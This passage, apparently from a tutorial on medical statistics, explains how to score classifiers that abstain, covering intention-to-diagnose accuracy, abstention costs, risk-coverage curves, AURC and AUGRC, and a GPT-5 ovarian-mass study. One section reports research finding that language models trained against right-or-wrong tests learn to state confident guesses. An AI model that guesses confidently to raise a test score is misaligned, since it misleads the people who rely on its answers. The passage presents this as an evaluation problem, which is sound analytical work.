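Whether the scans are missing at random depends on why they were unreadable. In *Calcium scoring*, 90% of the unreadable scans were blurred by motion, which may have little to do with what the scan would have shown. But 18%, including some of the blurred ones, had heavy calcium deposits, which are a sign of diseased arteries and make a narrowing harder to judge. Even if a radiologist had been willing to read those scans, the readings would probably have been less accurate than average.

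A confidence threshold violates the assumption by design, because it withholds the answers most likely to be wrong. Even if 60% of the 275 answers withheld at Hospital B were right, the classifier's accuracy on all patients would be only 83.5%, compared with 92.4% on answered patients. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that when the assumption fails, the size and direction of the error are hard to predict.

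Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, reviewed the methods available. Besides exclusion and the three simple ways of recoding an abstention, they found:

- reporting a separate "test yield", the share of patients who get a positive or negative result, which is the same as coverage
- multiple imputation, which fills in each missing result several times with plausible values and combines the analyses
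- models of the kind that Ma and colleagues built, including Bayesian versions
- latent class models, which are useful when the reference test is also imperfect.

They also adopt the distinction that Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues draw in *Diagnostic accuracy studies* between invalid results and valid but unclear ones. A blurred scan is invalid because it carries no usable information about the disease, so an analyst can treat it much like missing data. A blood value in the gray zone is valid because the laboratory measured it correctly and it is informative about the patient. Most abstentions by a confidence threshold are valid in this sense. At Hospital B, 200 of the 275 patients without an answer are sick, so an abstention raises the probability of disease from 50% to 73%.

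Stahlmann and colleagues found that researchers hardly ever use the more complex methods, and that few of the papers proposing them provide software. They don't recommend one method over the others, because nobody has compared them systematically.

### GPT-5 and a checklist on 300 ovarian masses

The counting rule can also change which of two classifiers looks better. In *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT (GPT-5) on 300 adnexal masses, growths on or near an ovary. Surgeons had removed all of them, and laboratory examination found 155 malignant and 145 benign. An expert examined each patient with ultrasound and described the mass in standard terms, and the researchers gave the model only this written description, without any images.

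Prompt A gave the structure of the mass, its size and a score for its blood flow. Prompt B added the blood level of CA125, a protein often raised in ovarian cancer. The researchers submitted each case once per prompt and coded a response as inconclusive if it wasn't clearly "benign" or "malignant".

They also applied the Simple Rules, a checklist of five ultrasound features that suggest a benign mass and five that suggest a malignant one. The result is inconclusive if a mass has features of both kinds or of neither. The expert classified all 300 masses using their own judgment and was right for 262.

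| Method | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive | Accuracy, inconclusive counted as wrong | Accuracy, inconclusive excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 262 | 38 | 0 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Simple Rules | 200 | 26 | 74 | 66.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5, prompt A | 220 | 53 | 27 | 73.3% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5, prompt B | 224 | 63 | 13 | 74.7% | 78.0% |

Soccio and colleagues used intention-to-diagnose analysis for their main results, in which prompt B is more accurate than prompt A. Excluding the inconclusive responses reverses that order. The paper doesn't give overall accuracy with exclusions, so we calculated the prompts' figures in the last column from its counts of right answers among conclusive cases (220 of 273 for A and 224 of 287 for B). Exclusion also moves the Simple Rules from the lowest accuracy in the table to the highest, slightly above the expert's.

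Compared with prompt A, prompt B produced 14 fewer inconclusive responses, 4 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they explain why the ranking reverses. B scores higher when inconclusive responses count as errors, because it gave more right answers, but lower when they are excluded, because most of its extra answers were wrong.

### A reward for guessing

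Replacing each of the 27 inconclusive responses to prompt A with a coin toss would raise its accuracy from 73.3% to about 77.8%, higher than prompt B's, because about half of the guesses would be right. Coin tosses would raise the Simple Rules' accuracy from 66.7% to about 79%. At Hospital B, tossing a coin for the 275 unanswered patients would raise the intention-to-diagnose accuracy from 67% to about 81%, but it would also raise the number of wrong diagnoses from 55 to about 192.

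The main objection to counting abstentions as errors is that an abstention then always scores as badly as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of being right. Designers who want the best score will therefore remove the option to abstain, even if the hospital's doctors would prefer a "don't know" to a guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about language models, which often state falsehoods with confidence when they could have said "I don't know". If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores zero. The best strategy is therefore never to abstain, however uncertain the answer. Nine of the ten widely used language model tests the paper examined grade answers simply as right or wrong.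 The paper argues that developers who optimize models for such tests are training them to state guesses with confidence instead of abstaining.

Some evidence suggests that changing the reward changes a model's behavior. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models with a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

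This objection to intention-to-diagnose analysis is weaker when the classifier is finished and its threshold is fixed, because no one will change either to improve the score, and the result is still a valid lower limit. The score causes problems when designers use it to choose a threshold or hospitals use it to choose a product. A hospital that ranked ovarian cancer tests this way would prefer a version of the Simple Rules that tossed a coin in inconclusive cases to one that abstained.

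Excluding abstained patients has the opposite fault, because it doesn't penalize abstention at all. A better score must penalize abstentions, but less than errors.

### A cost between zero and one

The simplest such score gives a wrong answer a cost of 1 and an abstention a cost of c:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error rate} + c \times \text{abstention rate}$$

The error and abstention rates are both shares of all patients, so the error rate at Hospital B is 5.5% (55 of 1,000), not the 7.6% among patients who received a prediction. With c = 0.1, the loss is 5.5% + 0.1 × 27.5%, or 8.25%. Here c is Chow's penalty for abstaining, used to score a finished classifier.

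With c = 1, the score equals 100% minus intention-to-diagnose accuracy. With c = 0, a classifier can get a perfect score by refusing everyone. As with Chow's penalty, c should normally be below 0.5 when there are two possible diagnoses and both kinds of error are equally harmful.

Kalai and colleagues propose an equivalent rule for language models. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

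$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering. If we measure each outcome by how far it falls short of a right answer, an abstention costs 1 point and a wrong answer costs 10. An abstention is then a tenth as bad as an error, and in general c = 1 − t.

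They want t stated in the question, because a model otherwise has no information about how much certainty the grader expects. The designers of a medical classifier similarly need to know c before they set its threshold. A classifier whose threshold suits c = 0.1 will abstain too often for a hospital that scores it with c = 0.4.

The ovarian study shows how much the ranking depends on c:

| Method | Loss with c = 0.1 | Loss with c = 0.3 | Loss with c = 1 |
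|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Simple Rules | 11.1% | 16.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5, prompt A | 18.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5, prompt B | 21.4% | 22.3% | 25.3% |

Prompt B has a lower loss than prompt A only if c is above 10/14, or about 0.71. With c that high, tossing a coin would give a lower expected loss than abstaining, so A is the better prompt for any hospital that has a use for inconclusive answers. The Simple Rules have a lower loss than the expert only if c is below about 0.16. Even then, many doctors would prefer the expert, because the expert called 10 malignant masses benign and the Simple Rules called 21 benign.

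### Deriving the cost from what happens after a referral

A hospital doesn't have to pick c by intuition. Suppose that a share w of referred patients end up with a wrong diagnosis anyway, and that the referral itself, with its delay, expense and discomfort, is h times as bad as a wrong diagnosis. Each abstention then adds w + h to the expected harm, so

$$c = w + h$$

If Hospital B's specialists misdiagnose 5% of the patients referred to them, and its doctors consider 20 referrals as bad as one wrong diagnosis, then w and h are both 0.05 and c is 0.1. A follow-up test would have a larger h if it carried a serious risk of complications, and a larger w if it were little better than the classifier.

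w should come from the patients who actually get referred, because they are harder to diagnose than average. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of IOTA Simple Rules, the ADNEX Model*, applied the Simple Rules to 429 adnexal masses. The rules were inconclusive for 81, of which 36 were malignant. They then looked at how two other ultrasound methods classified those 81. ADNEX calculates a risk of cancer from ultrasound features and patient data, and O-RADS sorts masses into risk categories.

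| Second method on the 81 inconclusive masses | Missed cancers | False alarms | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNEX | 6 | 18 | 30% |
| O-RADS | 1 | 29 | 37% |

ADNEX was wrong for 17% of all 429 masses, so a hospital that used this figure for w would underestimate the cost of an abstention. With w at 0.30, abstaining and applying ADNEX gains little over guessing, even before we count the harm of the referral. *Diagnostic Performance of Risk of Malignancy Algorithm (ROMA)* instead recommends an expert ultrasound examination for inconclusive masses. The figures from Wu and colleagues are only a rough guide, because the data were already missing several common types of benign mass when the study began, and the researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

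These values of w treat a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad and counts as 1, a false alarm counts as 0.1. The average harm from errors is then about 0.10 per referred patient with ADNEX and 0.05 with O-RADS. The harm from abstaining falls sharply, and O-RADS becomes the better second test. The hospital has to weight the classifier's own errors in the same way.

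An abstention can also cost more for a sick patient than for a healthy one. If a fifth of referred patients never attend their appointment, 40 of the 200 sick patients on whom Hospital B's classifier abstained will go without a diagnosis, while the 15 healthy patients who stay away lose almost nothing. The hospital can use separate costs for the two groups:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error rate} + c_{\text{sick}}\,A_{\text{sick}} + c_{\text{healthy}}\,A_{\text{healthy}}$$

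Here A is the share of all patients who are in that group and get no answer, which is 20% for the sick and 7.5% for the healthy. The simple counting rules are extreme cases of this formula. Counting an abstention as positive sets the cost to 0 for the sick and 1 for the healthy, and counting it as negative does the reverse. Intention-to-diagnose analysis sets both costs to 1. Most hospitals' costs will fall between these extremes.

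Nobody will know c precisely, but a rough range is often enough to choose a threshold. Of the three thresholds considered earlier for Hospital B, the raised one, with 45 errors and 305 abstentions, has the lowest loss if c is below about 0.33. The lowered one, with 85 errors and 200 abstentions, is best if c is above 0.4. The unchanged threshold is best only between those values. A hospital with quick and reliable specialists can therefore raise the threshold without working out whether c is 0.05 or 0.2.

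The cost of each referral can also rise with the number of referrals. Suppose Hospital B's specialists can see 200 of every 1,000 patients promptly, at a cost of 0.1 each, and any other referred patients wait for months, at a cost of 0.5 each. The loss per 1,000 patients is then 117.5 (45 + 20 + 52.5) with the raised threshold, 112.5 with the unchanged one and 105 with the lowered one. The lowered threshold has a smaller loss than the unchanged one because, once the specialists are fully booked, referring 75 fewer patients reduces the loss by more than the 30 extra errors increase it.

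## Comparing classifiers that abstain on different patients

Suppose a vendor offers Hospital B a second classifier. It makes predictions for 600 of the hospital's 1,000 patients, and 564 of them are correct, so its selective accuracy is 94.0%, compared with 92.4% for the current classifier. The hospital then looks at the 580 patients for whom both classifiers made a prediction.

| Right answers | Current classifier | New classifier |
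|---|---|---|
| All the patients it answered | 670 of 725 (92.4%) | 564 of 600 (94.0%) |
| Patients with an answer from both | 555 of 580 (95.7%) | 545 of 580 (94.0%) |
| Patients with an answer from this one only | 115 of 145 (79.3%) | 19 of 20 (95.0%) |

The current classifier is more accurate on the 580 patients for whom both classifiers give an answer. Its selective accuracy is lower because it also answers for 145 patients, mostly harder ones, on whom the new classifier abstains. Accuracy on the 580 shared patients isn't enough to choose between the classifiers either, because it leaves out those 145. Across all 1,000 patients, the current classifier gives 106 more right answers and 19 more wrong ones. Whether that makes it the better classifier depends on how harmful an abstention is, which also determined which GPT-5 prompt was better in the adnexal mass study.

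Two classifiers that make identical predictions can have different selective scores when they abstain on different inputs. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) compares two confidence thresholds, 0.8 and 0.5, on the same image classifier. At 0.8, the average score on answered images was 0.06 higher (1 is perfect) and coverage was 20 percentage points lower than at 0.5.

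### Matching the abstention rate

One remedy is to compare the classifiers at the same abstention rate. If each makes predictions for 800 of the same 1,000 patients, the one with fewer wrong predictions also has more correct ones, and both lead to 200 referrals. They may still abstain on different patients, and one may abstain on more sick patients than the other.

Matching also reduces the number of diagnoses the hospital has to confirm. If both classifiers give a patient the same diagnosis, or both abstain, that patient adds equally to their error counts. If their outputs differ for 150 of the 1,000 patients, the hospital can find out which classifier makes fewer errors by confirming only those 150 patients' diagnoses.

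Researchers usually match the classifiers' abstention rates during development, as Pugnana and colleagues did by setting each method's threshold at the same percentile of its scores. The rates can still differ on new patients. Suppose Hospital A's classifier is compared with a second one that abstains on 20% of sick patients and 20% of healthy patients. Both classifiers abstain on 20% of patients at Hospital A, but at Hospital B the first classifier's rate rises to 27.5% while the second's stays at 20%.

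The drift can be much larger. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that sends an image to a radiologist if five networks disagree too much or if their average probability of cancer is intermediate. With the disagreement check set to hold back a fifth of the images, the whole policy sent 31.1% of held-out images to review. With the check set to hold back half, the policy, applied unchanged to 614 images from another collection, sent 83.7% to review.

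An evaluator can instead choose new thresholds so that each classifier abstains on exactly 20% of the new patients. This doesn't show how the vendors' own thresholds perform, so the study should first report the errors and abstentions at the vendors' thresholds.

### Drawing and reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows a classifier's error rate at every abstention rate. To draw one, the evaluator sorts the patients from the most confident prediction to the least, then calculates what the error rate would be if the classifier made predictions for only the first patient, the first two, and so on up to all of them. The curve plots each error rate against the share of patients who received a prediction.

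Suppose two classifiers, X and Y, each misdiagnose two of ten patients. When each classifier's predictions are ranked from most to least confident, X's errors are at ranks 1 and 10, and Y's are at ranks 5 and 6.

| Patients answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's error rate | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 12.5% | 11% | 20% |
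| Y's error rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 33% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 20% |

The right-hand end of the curve is the error rate when every patient gets an answer, and moving left means abstaining more. The curve falls toward the left if the confidence score is useful, and should stay roughly level if the score is no better than random. The left-hand end is erratic because it depends on so few patients that a single error puts X's curve at 100%.

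Rabanser and Papernot compare the curve with the best possible curve for the same predictions, obtained by ranking every wrong answer below every right one. For a classifier that is right about 80% of patients, the best curve stays at zero error up to 80% coverage, then rises to 20% at full coverage. The gap between the two curves shows how much the ranking could improve, although no score can close it completely if some patients' findings are ambiguous.

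The order of patients with tied scores is arbitrary, so the evaluation needs a rule for handling ties. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages the result over all possible orders of the tied patients. The rule matters most when many patients share a score. When Jiang and colleagues ranked rare-disease patients by Exomiser's top score, the most confident tenth fell inside one block of tied patients, so accuracy in that tenth could be anything from 0% to 4.3% depending on the order.

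Pooling predictions from several models can also distort the curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the data into five parts and tests a separately calibrated model on each. A confidence of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in all five, so a curve drawn from the pooled predictions can differ noticeably from the average of the five curves. Sadib and colleagues replaced each score with its rank within its own part before pooling.

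The curves for X and Y cross at 50% coverage, so neither classifier is better at every abstention rate. A hospital that caps abstention at 20% would compare them at 80% coverage, where X gets one of its eight answers wrong and Y gets two. A clinic that wants automatic answers for only its clearest 40% of patients would prefer Y, which makes no errors there. With ten patients, these differences could easily be due to chance. In a real comparison, the evaluator should calculate a confidence interval for the difference at the chosen coverage before concluding that the curves cross.

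### Two areas under the curve

Researchers who compare many methods usually want one number for each. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average of selective risk over all coverage levels. A newer alternative, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), averages the number of errors among answered patients divided by the number of all patients. If e_k is the number of errors among the k most confident of n predictions, then

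$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e_k}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e_k}{n}$$

Lower is better for both.

| Classifier | Ranks of its errors | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 10 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| Y | 5 and 6 | 0.149 | 0.11 |

X's AURC is twice Y's, but their AUGRCs are equal. The reason is the weight that each measure gives to an error. An error at rank r is among the answers at every coverage from r patients up to n, and it adds 1/k to the selective risk each time. Its total contribution is

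$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=r}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\ \text{ to AURC} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n-r+1}{n^2}\ \text{ to AUGRC}$$

The error at rank 1 therefore contributes 0.293 of X's AURC of 0.303. With 1,000 patients, an error at rank 1 adds about 11 times as much to AURC as one at rank 500, but twice as much to AUGRC.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) introduced AUGRC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* because they consider AURC's weighting excessive. They accept selective risk at a fixed threshold, where a patient can use it to judge how far to trust an answer, but they object to averaging it over thresholds. When X answers only one of ten patients and is wrong, its selective risk is 100%, although only 10% of the patients have received a wrong diagnosis.

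They also derive a formula that links AUGRC to two familiar quantities:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-q)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here a is the accuracy when everyone gets an answer, and q is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Raising either a or q lowers AUGRC. X and Y both have a = 0.8 and q = 0.5, so their confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. If two confidence scores rank the same predictions, the score with the higher q also has the lower AUGRC, so reporting both metrics adds no independent evidence.

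The formula gives 0.10 for X and Y, not 0.11. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) explains that joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives 0.10, while adding up the points as above gives a result larger by the error rate divided by 2n. With 1,000 patients and the same error rate, the difference would be only 0.0001, but Kuboyama warns that it can change a close comparison.

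### Does the choice of area matter?

Traub and colleagues give an example from the CIFAR-10 photographs in which one method had higher accuracy and ranked errors better, yet had the worse AURC. A few of its 446 errors were very confident, and these had raised its AURC. The photographs behind them were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A medical study could have the same problem if its reference diagnoses contain mistakes, because a confident correct answer would then count as a confident error.

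They also ranked 13 confidence scores on six image collections, and the three best changed on five of the six when they used AUGRC instead of AURC. For this comparison, they averaged the ranks over 500 resamples of the test data and tuned some methods separately for each measure. Their appendix ranks identical models by both measures on the original test sets, and there the membership of the top three changes on only two collections. Changing the measure alone may therefore affect the top three less often than the main result suggests.

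Later researchers have not settled on one measure. Kuboyama uses AUGRC, Sadib and colleagues report both AUGRC and AURC, and *ShiftGuard* reports AURC together with the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considers AUGRC but keeps a version of AURC, called excess AURC, as its main measure. The study focuses on risk at low coverage, to which AUGRC gives less weight. Excess AURC is AURC minus the lowest value that the same predictions could have with a perfect ranking (0.031 for both X and Y). AUGRC and excess AURC ranked the study's methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.91.

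This disagreement is partly about how the classifier will be used. If a hospital lets it act alone on its most confident predictions, a confident error is especially harmful, so there is a case for weighting it heavily. If the hospital will use its predictions for 80% of patients anyway, an error on the most confident prediction out of 1,000 does no more harm than an error on the 700th, since both patients get a wrong diagnosis.

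Neither AURC nor AUGRC distinguishes a missed cancer from a false alarm when every error counts as 1. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves this for AURC by swapping two errors. Suppose one classifier's 10th most confident answer is a missed cancer and its 500th is a false alarm, while another has these two errors reversed. Their curves are identical, but the first classifier is more dangerous at any threshold that accepts the 10th answer but not the 500th. Traub and colleagues point out that AUGRC can use other measures of error, so an evaluator could give a missed cancer a larger loss.

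Comparing areas also requires more confirmed diagnoses than comparing classifiers at one matched rate. Two classifiers can give a patient the same diagnosis but rank the patient differently by confidence. If the diagnosis is wrong, the error counts more against the classifier that was more confident. In Kuboyama's 108 comparisons on nine data sets, labels for the cases where the classifiers disagreed were always enough to determine which was more accurate, but never which had the lower AUGRC. Determining the lower AUGRC required labels for at least 56–57% of all cases on average.

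### An average over thresholds or the threshold in use

A hospital uses one threshold, so an average over all thresholds may favor the wrong classifier for that hospital. Y's AURC is half of X's, but Y makes twice as many errors at 80% coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the same conflict in one of its experiments. A policy that is better at 50–70% coverage but worse at 80% can have the better area under the curve and still be the wrong choice for someone who needs 80%.

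Sadib and colleagues also found that a lower AURC or AUGRC didn't guarantee better triage. Two other uncertainty scores had lower values of both than the networks' disagreement, but no score was consistently best on all the practical outcomes, which included the share of images sent to review and the share of cancers for which the policy advised against a biopsy.

It helps to average over only the relevant part of the curve, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) calculates AURC over restricted coverage ranges for three uncertainty scores, on 14 combinations of data set and model. The entropy-based score had the lowest AURC in 11 of the 14 combinations over 50% to 100% coverage, and in 9 over 90% to 100%. At exactly 95% coverage, it had the lowest error rate in 7. A hospital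 that caps abstention at 20% could average over a range such as 75% to 85% coverage, to allow for some drift in the abstention rate.

Even a partial area depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a threshold still works on new patients. If every patient's confidence fell by 0.1 at a new hospital, both areas would stay the same, but a classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.85 would now abstain on everyone whose old score was below 0.95.

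### Estimating how the classifier would have done on everyone

We can also compare classifiers by the score each would have gotten if it had made a prediction for every patient. Choe and colleagues call this the counterfactual score. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so the image classifier has the same counterfactual score at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5.

An evaluator who has all the predictions can calculate the score directly. Choe and colleagues consider an evaluator who sees only the answers the classifier gives, for example, because a vendor hides the rest. They treat the hidden predictions as missing data, and their method requires two conditions.

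The first condition is that the scores are missing at random. Among patients with the same data x, whether the classifier abstains must be unrelated to whether its prediction would have been right. Testing on a new set of patients guarantees this, because whether the classifier abstains depends only on x and not on their true diagnoses. Ma and colleagues' version compares patients with the same true diagnosis instead of the same data, and a confidence threshold violates it.

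The second condition, positivity, is that every kind of patient has at least a small chance of getting a prediction. If the classifier makes a prediction for one in five patients with the same findings, the evaluator can use those patients to learn about the rest.

When both conditions hold, the evaluator fits two models. One, μ̂(x), uses the answered patients to predict the classifier's score from a patient's data. The other, p̂(x), estimates the probability that such a patient gets an answer. The estimate combines them:

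$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(x_i) + \frac{A_i}{\hat p(x_i)}\big(S_i-\hat\mu(x_i)\big)\right]$$

A_i is 1 if patient i got an answer and 0 otherwise, and S_i is the score for that answer. The first term predicts a score for every patient. The second corrects these predictions using the patients who got an answer, giving more weight to those who were unlikely to get one.

In a simulation, Choe and colleagues compared two classifiers that would have classified 86% and 74% of cases correctly if they had never abstained. Their selective accuracies were closer, at 86% and 81%. With flexible models for μ̂ and p̂, the method's 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals that used only the first term missed it at least 64% of the time. When both models were too simple for the data, the full method's intervals always missed it.

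A fixed confidence threshold violates the positivity condition because the classifier refuses every patient with certain findings. The evaluator therefore never sees a prediction for anyone like them. At Hospital B, the current classifier's 275 hidden predictions could all be wrong or all be right, so its accuracy on all patients could be anywhere from 67.0% to 94.5%. For the new classifier, the range is 56.4% to 96.4%. Without further assumptions, the hospital can't tell which classifier would be more accurate on all patients.

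Choe and colleagues tried their method on the image classifier with its two fixed thresholds. The confidence interval correctly included a difference of zero, but they attribute this to luck. The two versions abstained on similar images, and their hidden predictions on those images happened to have similar scores.

As a remedy, they propose requiring vendors to show evaluators a random share of the predictions that the classifier withholds. Suppose Hospital B's vendor reveals one in five, or 55 of the 275, and 33 of those are right. The hospital would estimate that 60% of all the withheld predictions are right, and that the classifier would be right for 83.5% of all patients if it never abstained. The standard deviation of the second estimate is just under 2 percentage points. Doctors don't need to see the revealed predictions, so patients' care need not change.

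None of this is necessary if the software stores the diagnoses it withholds and the hospital can read them. Once the hospital has confirmed the patients' true conditions, it can count how many of those diagnoses were right.

The counterfactual score also rewards good predictions that nobody receives, so it isn't always the right goal. Choe and colleagues compare it with an earlier score by Condessa and colleagues, which counts an abstention as a success if the withheld prediction would have been wrong. In their example, two classifiers abstain on the same 40 of 100 cases, where one would have been right about 80% of the time and the other about 60%. The first has the higher counterfactual score (0.90 against 0.80), but the second has the higher score under the earlier rule (0.72 against 0.66) because more of its abstentions prevented an error. The counterfactual score suits a hospital that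 may need the withheld predictions, for example when the radiologist who reviews a case can't decide either. If a specialist reliably diagnoses every patient the classifier abstains on, errors in the predictions it does give matter much more than the quality of those it withholds.

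## What a report on new patients should contain

A hospital can't calculate most of these figures if it didn't collect the right data during the test. If nobody records which images failed or follows up the patients who got no answer, the hospital can't tell who the classifier refused. A test on new patients therefore needs a written protocol before it starts.

### Decisions before the first patient

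The protocol should state the exact version of the classifier, the threshold, which outputs count as abstentions, and the scoring rule. Hospital B's protocol might specify Hospital A's software with its threshold unchanged, a cap of 20%, and a penalty of 0.1 for each abstention.

Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold after seeing the results can make a test look better than it is, especially in a small study. The scoring rule also needs to be set in advance, because someone who already had Hospital B's results could choose a rule that gives a sensitivity of 54% or one that gives 94%.

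Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026) set their cutoffs before testing in *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease and similar disorders. They had records for 3,434 people in a Canadian research network: 2,853 with Parkinson's disease, 171 in a mixed group of atypical disorders, and 410 healthy. In each round they fitted their models on about 60% of the people, set cutoffs on another 20%, and applied those cutoffs unchanged to the rest. They used conformal prediction, which gave each person a list of one, two or three possible diagnoses.

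When the main model had to give a single diagnosis, it was right for 89% of the test records but only 10% of the atypical ones. Its lists contained the recorded diagnosis for 93% of all records and 98% of the atypical ones. Combining the lists from 21 analyses, which made different assumptions about missing data, raised these figures to about 99% and 100%, but the lists got longer. The published counts and averages imply these shares:

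| Length of the list | Main model | 21 analyses combined |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 29% | 3% |
| Two diagnoses | 57% | 66% |
| All three | 14% | 32% |

The main model's abstention rate is 14% if only a list of all three diagnoses counts as "don't know", but 71% if any list of more than one does. A designer who hadn't defined abstention in advance could report either figure against a 20% cap.

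The study doesn't show how fixed cutoffs would perform at a new hospital. All the records came from one network, and Bi and colleagues calculated new cutoffs for each split of the data. They had also developed their methods on the same people. The combined lists contained all three diagnoses for 97% of the records with the least information, so a clinic with sparser records could have a much higher abstention rate.

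### How many patients, and which ones

To estimate an abstention rate near p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

patients. For a rate near 20% and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 683. A margin of 5 points requires only 246 patients, while a margin of 1 point requires 6,147. The hospital should choose the number in advance, because a team that stops as soon as the rate looks good will tend to report too low a rate.

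If the true rate is 23%, a test on 683 patients has slightly less than an even chance of producing an interval that excludes 20%, even though its margin is 3 points. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,440 patients. If the true rate is as high as Hospital B's, the interval from 683 patients would exclude 20% about 99% of the time.

Estimating separate abstention rates for sick and healthy patients requires a larger sample. At a prevalence of 20%, a group of 683 includes about 137 sick patients. If the classifier abstains on 40% of them, the margin of error for that rate is about 8 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points requires 369 sick patients, or about 1,850 patients in all.

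The formula assumes independent patients. Three scans of the same person provide less information than scans of three people, because a classifier that abstains on one of a person's scans will often abstain on the others. Bi and colleagues tested each person three times, which gave 10,302 records, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling people instead of records.

The hospital should also include every eligible patient in order of arrival, so that nobody can leave out the difficult ones. Pavlou and colleagues describe ultrasound tests for blood clots in the leg, which had a sensitivity of 70% in a study of consecutive patients. Studies that selected patients in other ways reported 100%, possibly because they left out complex cases or ambiguous results. Leaving out such patients would probably lower a classifier's abstention rate too.

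### Unreadable images and refusals

Some patients get no answer because an image is unreadable or a laboratory loses a sample. The hospital should count these failures separately from the classifier's refusals, since a repeat scan may fix an unreadable image but usually won't resolve a refusal. The protocol should define what counts as a failure, and staff should check for failures before they see the classifier's output. Otherwise, they could relabel refusals as bad images to bring the abstention rate under the cap.

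If 20 more patients had come to Hospital B and all had unreadable images, the classifier's abstention rate would still be 275 of 1,000, or 27.5%, but 295 of 1,020 patients, or 28.9%, would have no answer. The abstention rate should be compared with the cap, while the 28.9% is the share of patients who need further attention from the clinic.

Shinkins and colleagues recommend reporting failures and their causes outside the main table of results, so readers can judge whether the failures are related to the disease. In a study of heart ultrasound, for example, doctors' ability to read the image was related to how heavily the valve was calcified.

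In a study of CT scans for bladder cancer, 5 of 747 scans failed for technical reasons. The failures were unrelated to cancer, so the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures but still reported them. Another 111 scans were readable but inconclusive. Specificity would have been 100% if these had also been left out, but it is 83% when they are counted as positive.

### When some diagnoses are missing

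The hospital should establish the true diagnosis of every patient, including those on whom the classifier abstained. Some referred patients will miss their appointments, so the report should show how much the missing diagnoses could change the results.

Suppose T sick patients got a positive result, the hospital knows of D sick patients in total, and m patients without an answer have no confirmed diagnosis. Those m patients could all be healthy or all be sick, so the intention-to-diagnose sensitivity must satisfy

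$$\frac{T}{D+m} \;\le\; \text{sensitivity} \;\le\; \frac{T}{D}$$

The same reasoning gives limits for the other figures. The table shows these limits for Hospital B if 60 of the 275 abstained patients (45 sick and 15 healthy) had no confirmed diagnosis, and if none of the 275 had one.

| Figure | All diagnoses known | 60 missing | All 275 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 45.5–51.5% | 30.0–57.5% |
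| Abstention rate among the sick | 40% | 34.1–41.7% | 0–47.8% |
| Abstention rate among the healthy | 15% | 12.4–22.0% | 0–39.3% |
| Intention-to-diagnose sensitivity | 54% | 52.4–59.3% | 47.0–90.0% |
| Intention-to-diagnose specificity | 80% | 73.4–82.5% | 57.1–94.1% |

Sensitivity and specificity can't both be at their upper limits. If all the patients with missing diagnoses are healthy, sensitivity is at its highest and specificity at its lowest. The limits describe only these 1,000 patients, so they don't account for sampling error. The overall abstention rate and the selective accuracy don't change, because neither depends on the diagnoses of abstained patients.

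Missing diagnoses among the answered patients can distort the accuracy figures more. Suppose Hospital B confirms the diagnoses of all 295 patients with positive results but only 100 of the 430 with negative ones, chosen at random, and finds that 7 of the 100 are sick. Calculated from the confirmed cases alone, sensitivity among answered patients would be 270/277, or 97%, and specificity 93/118, or 79%. The actual figures are 90% and 94%. This error is called verification bias.

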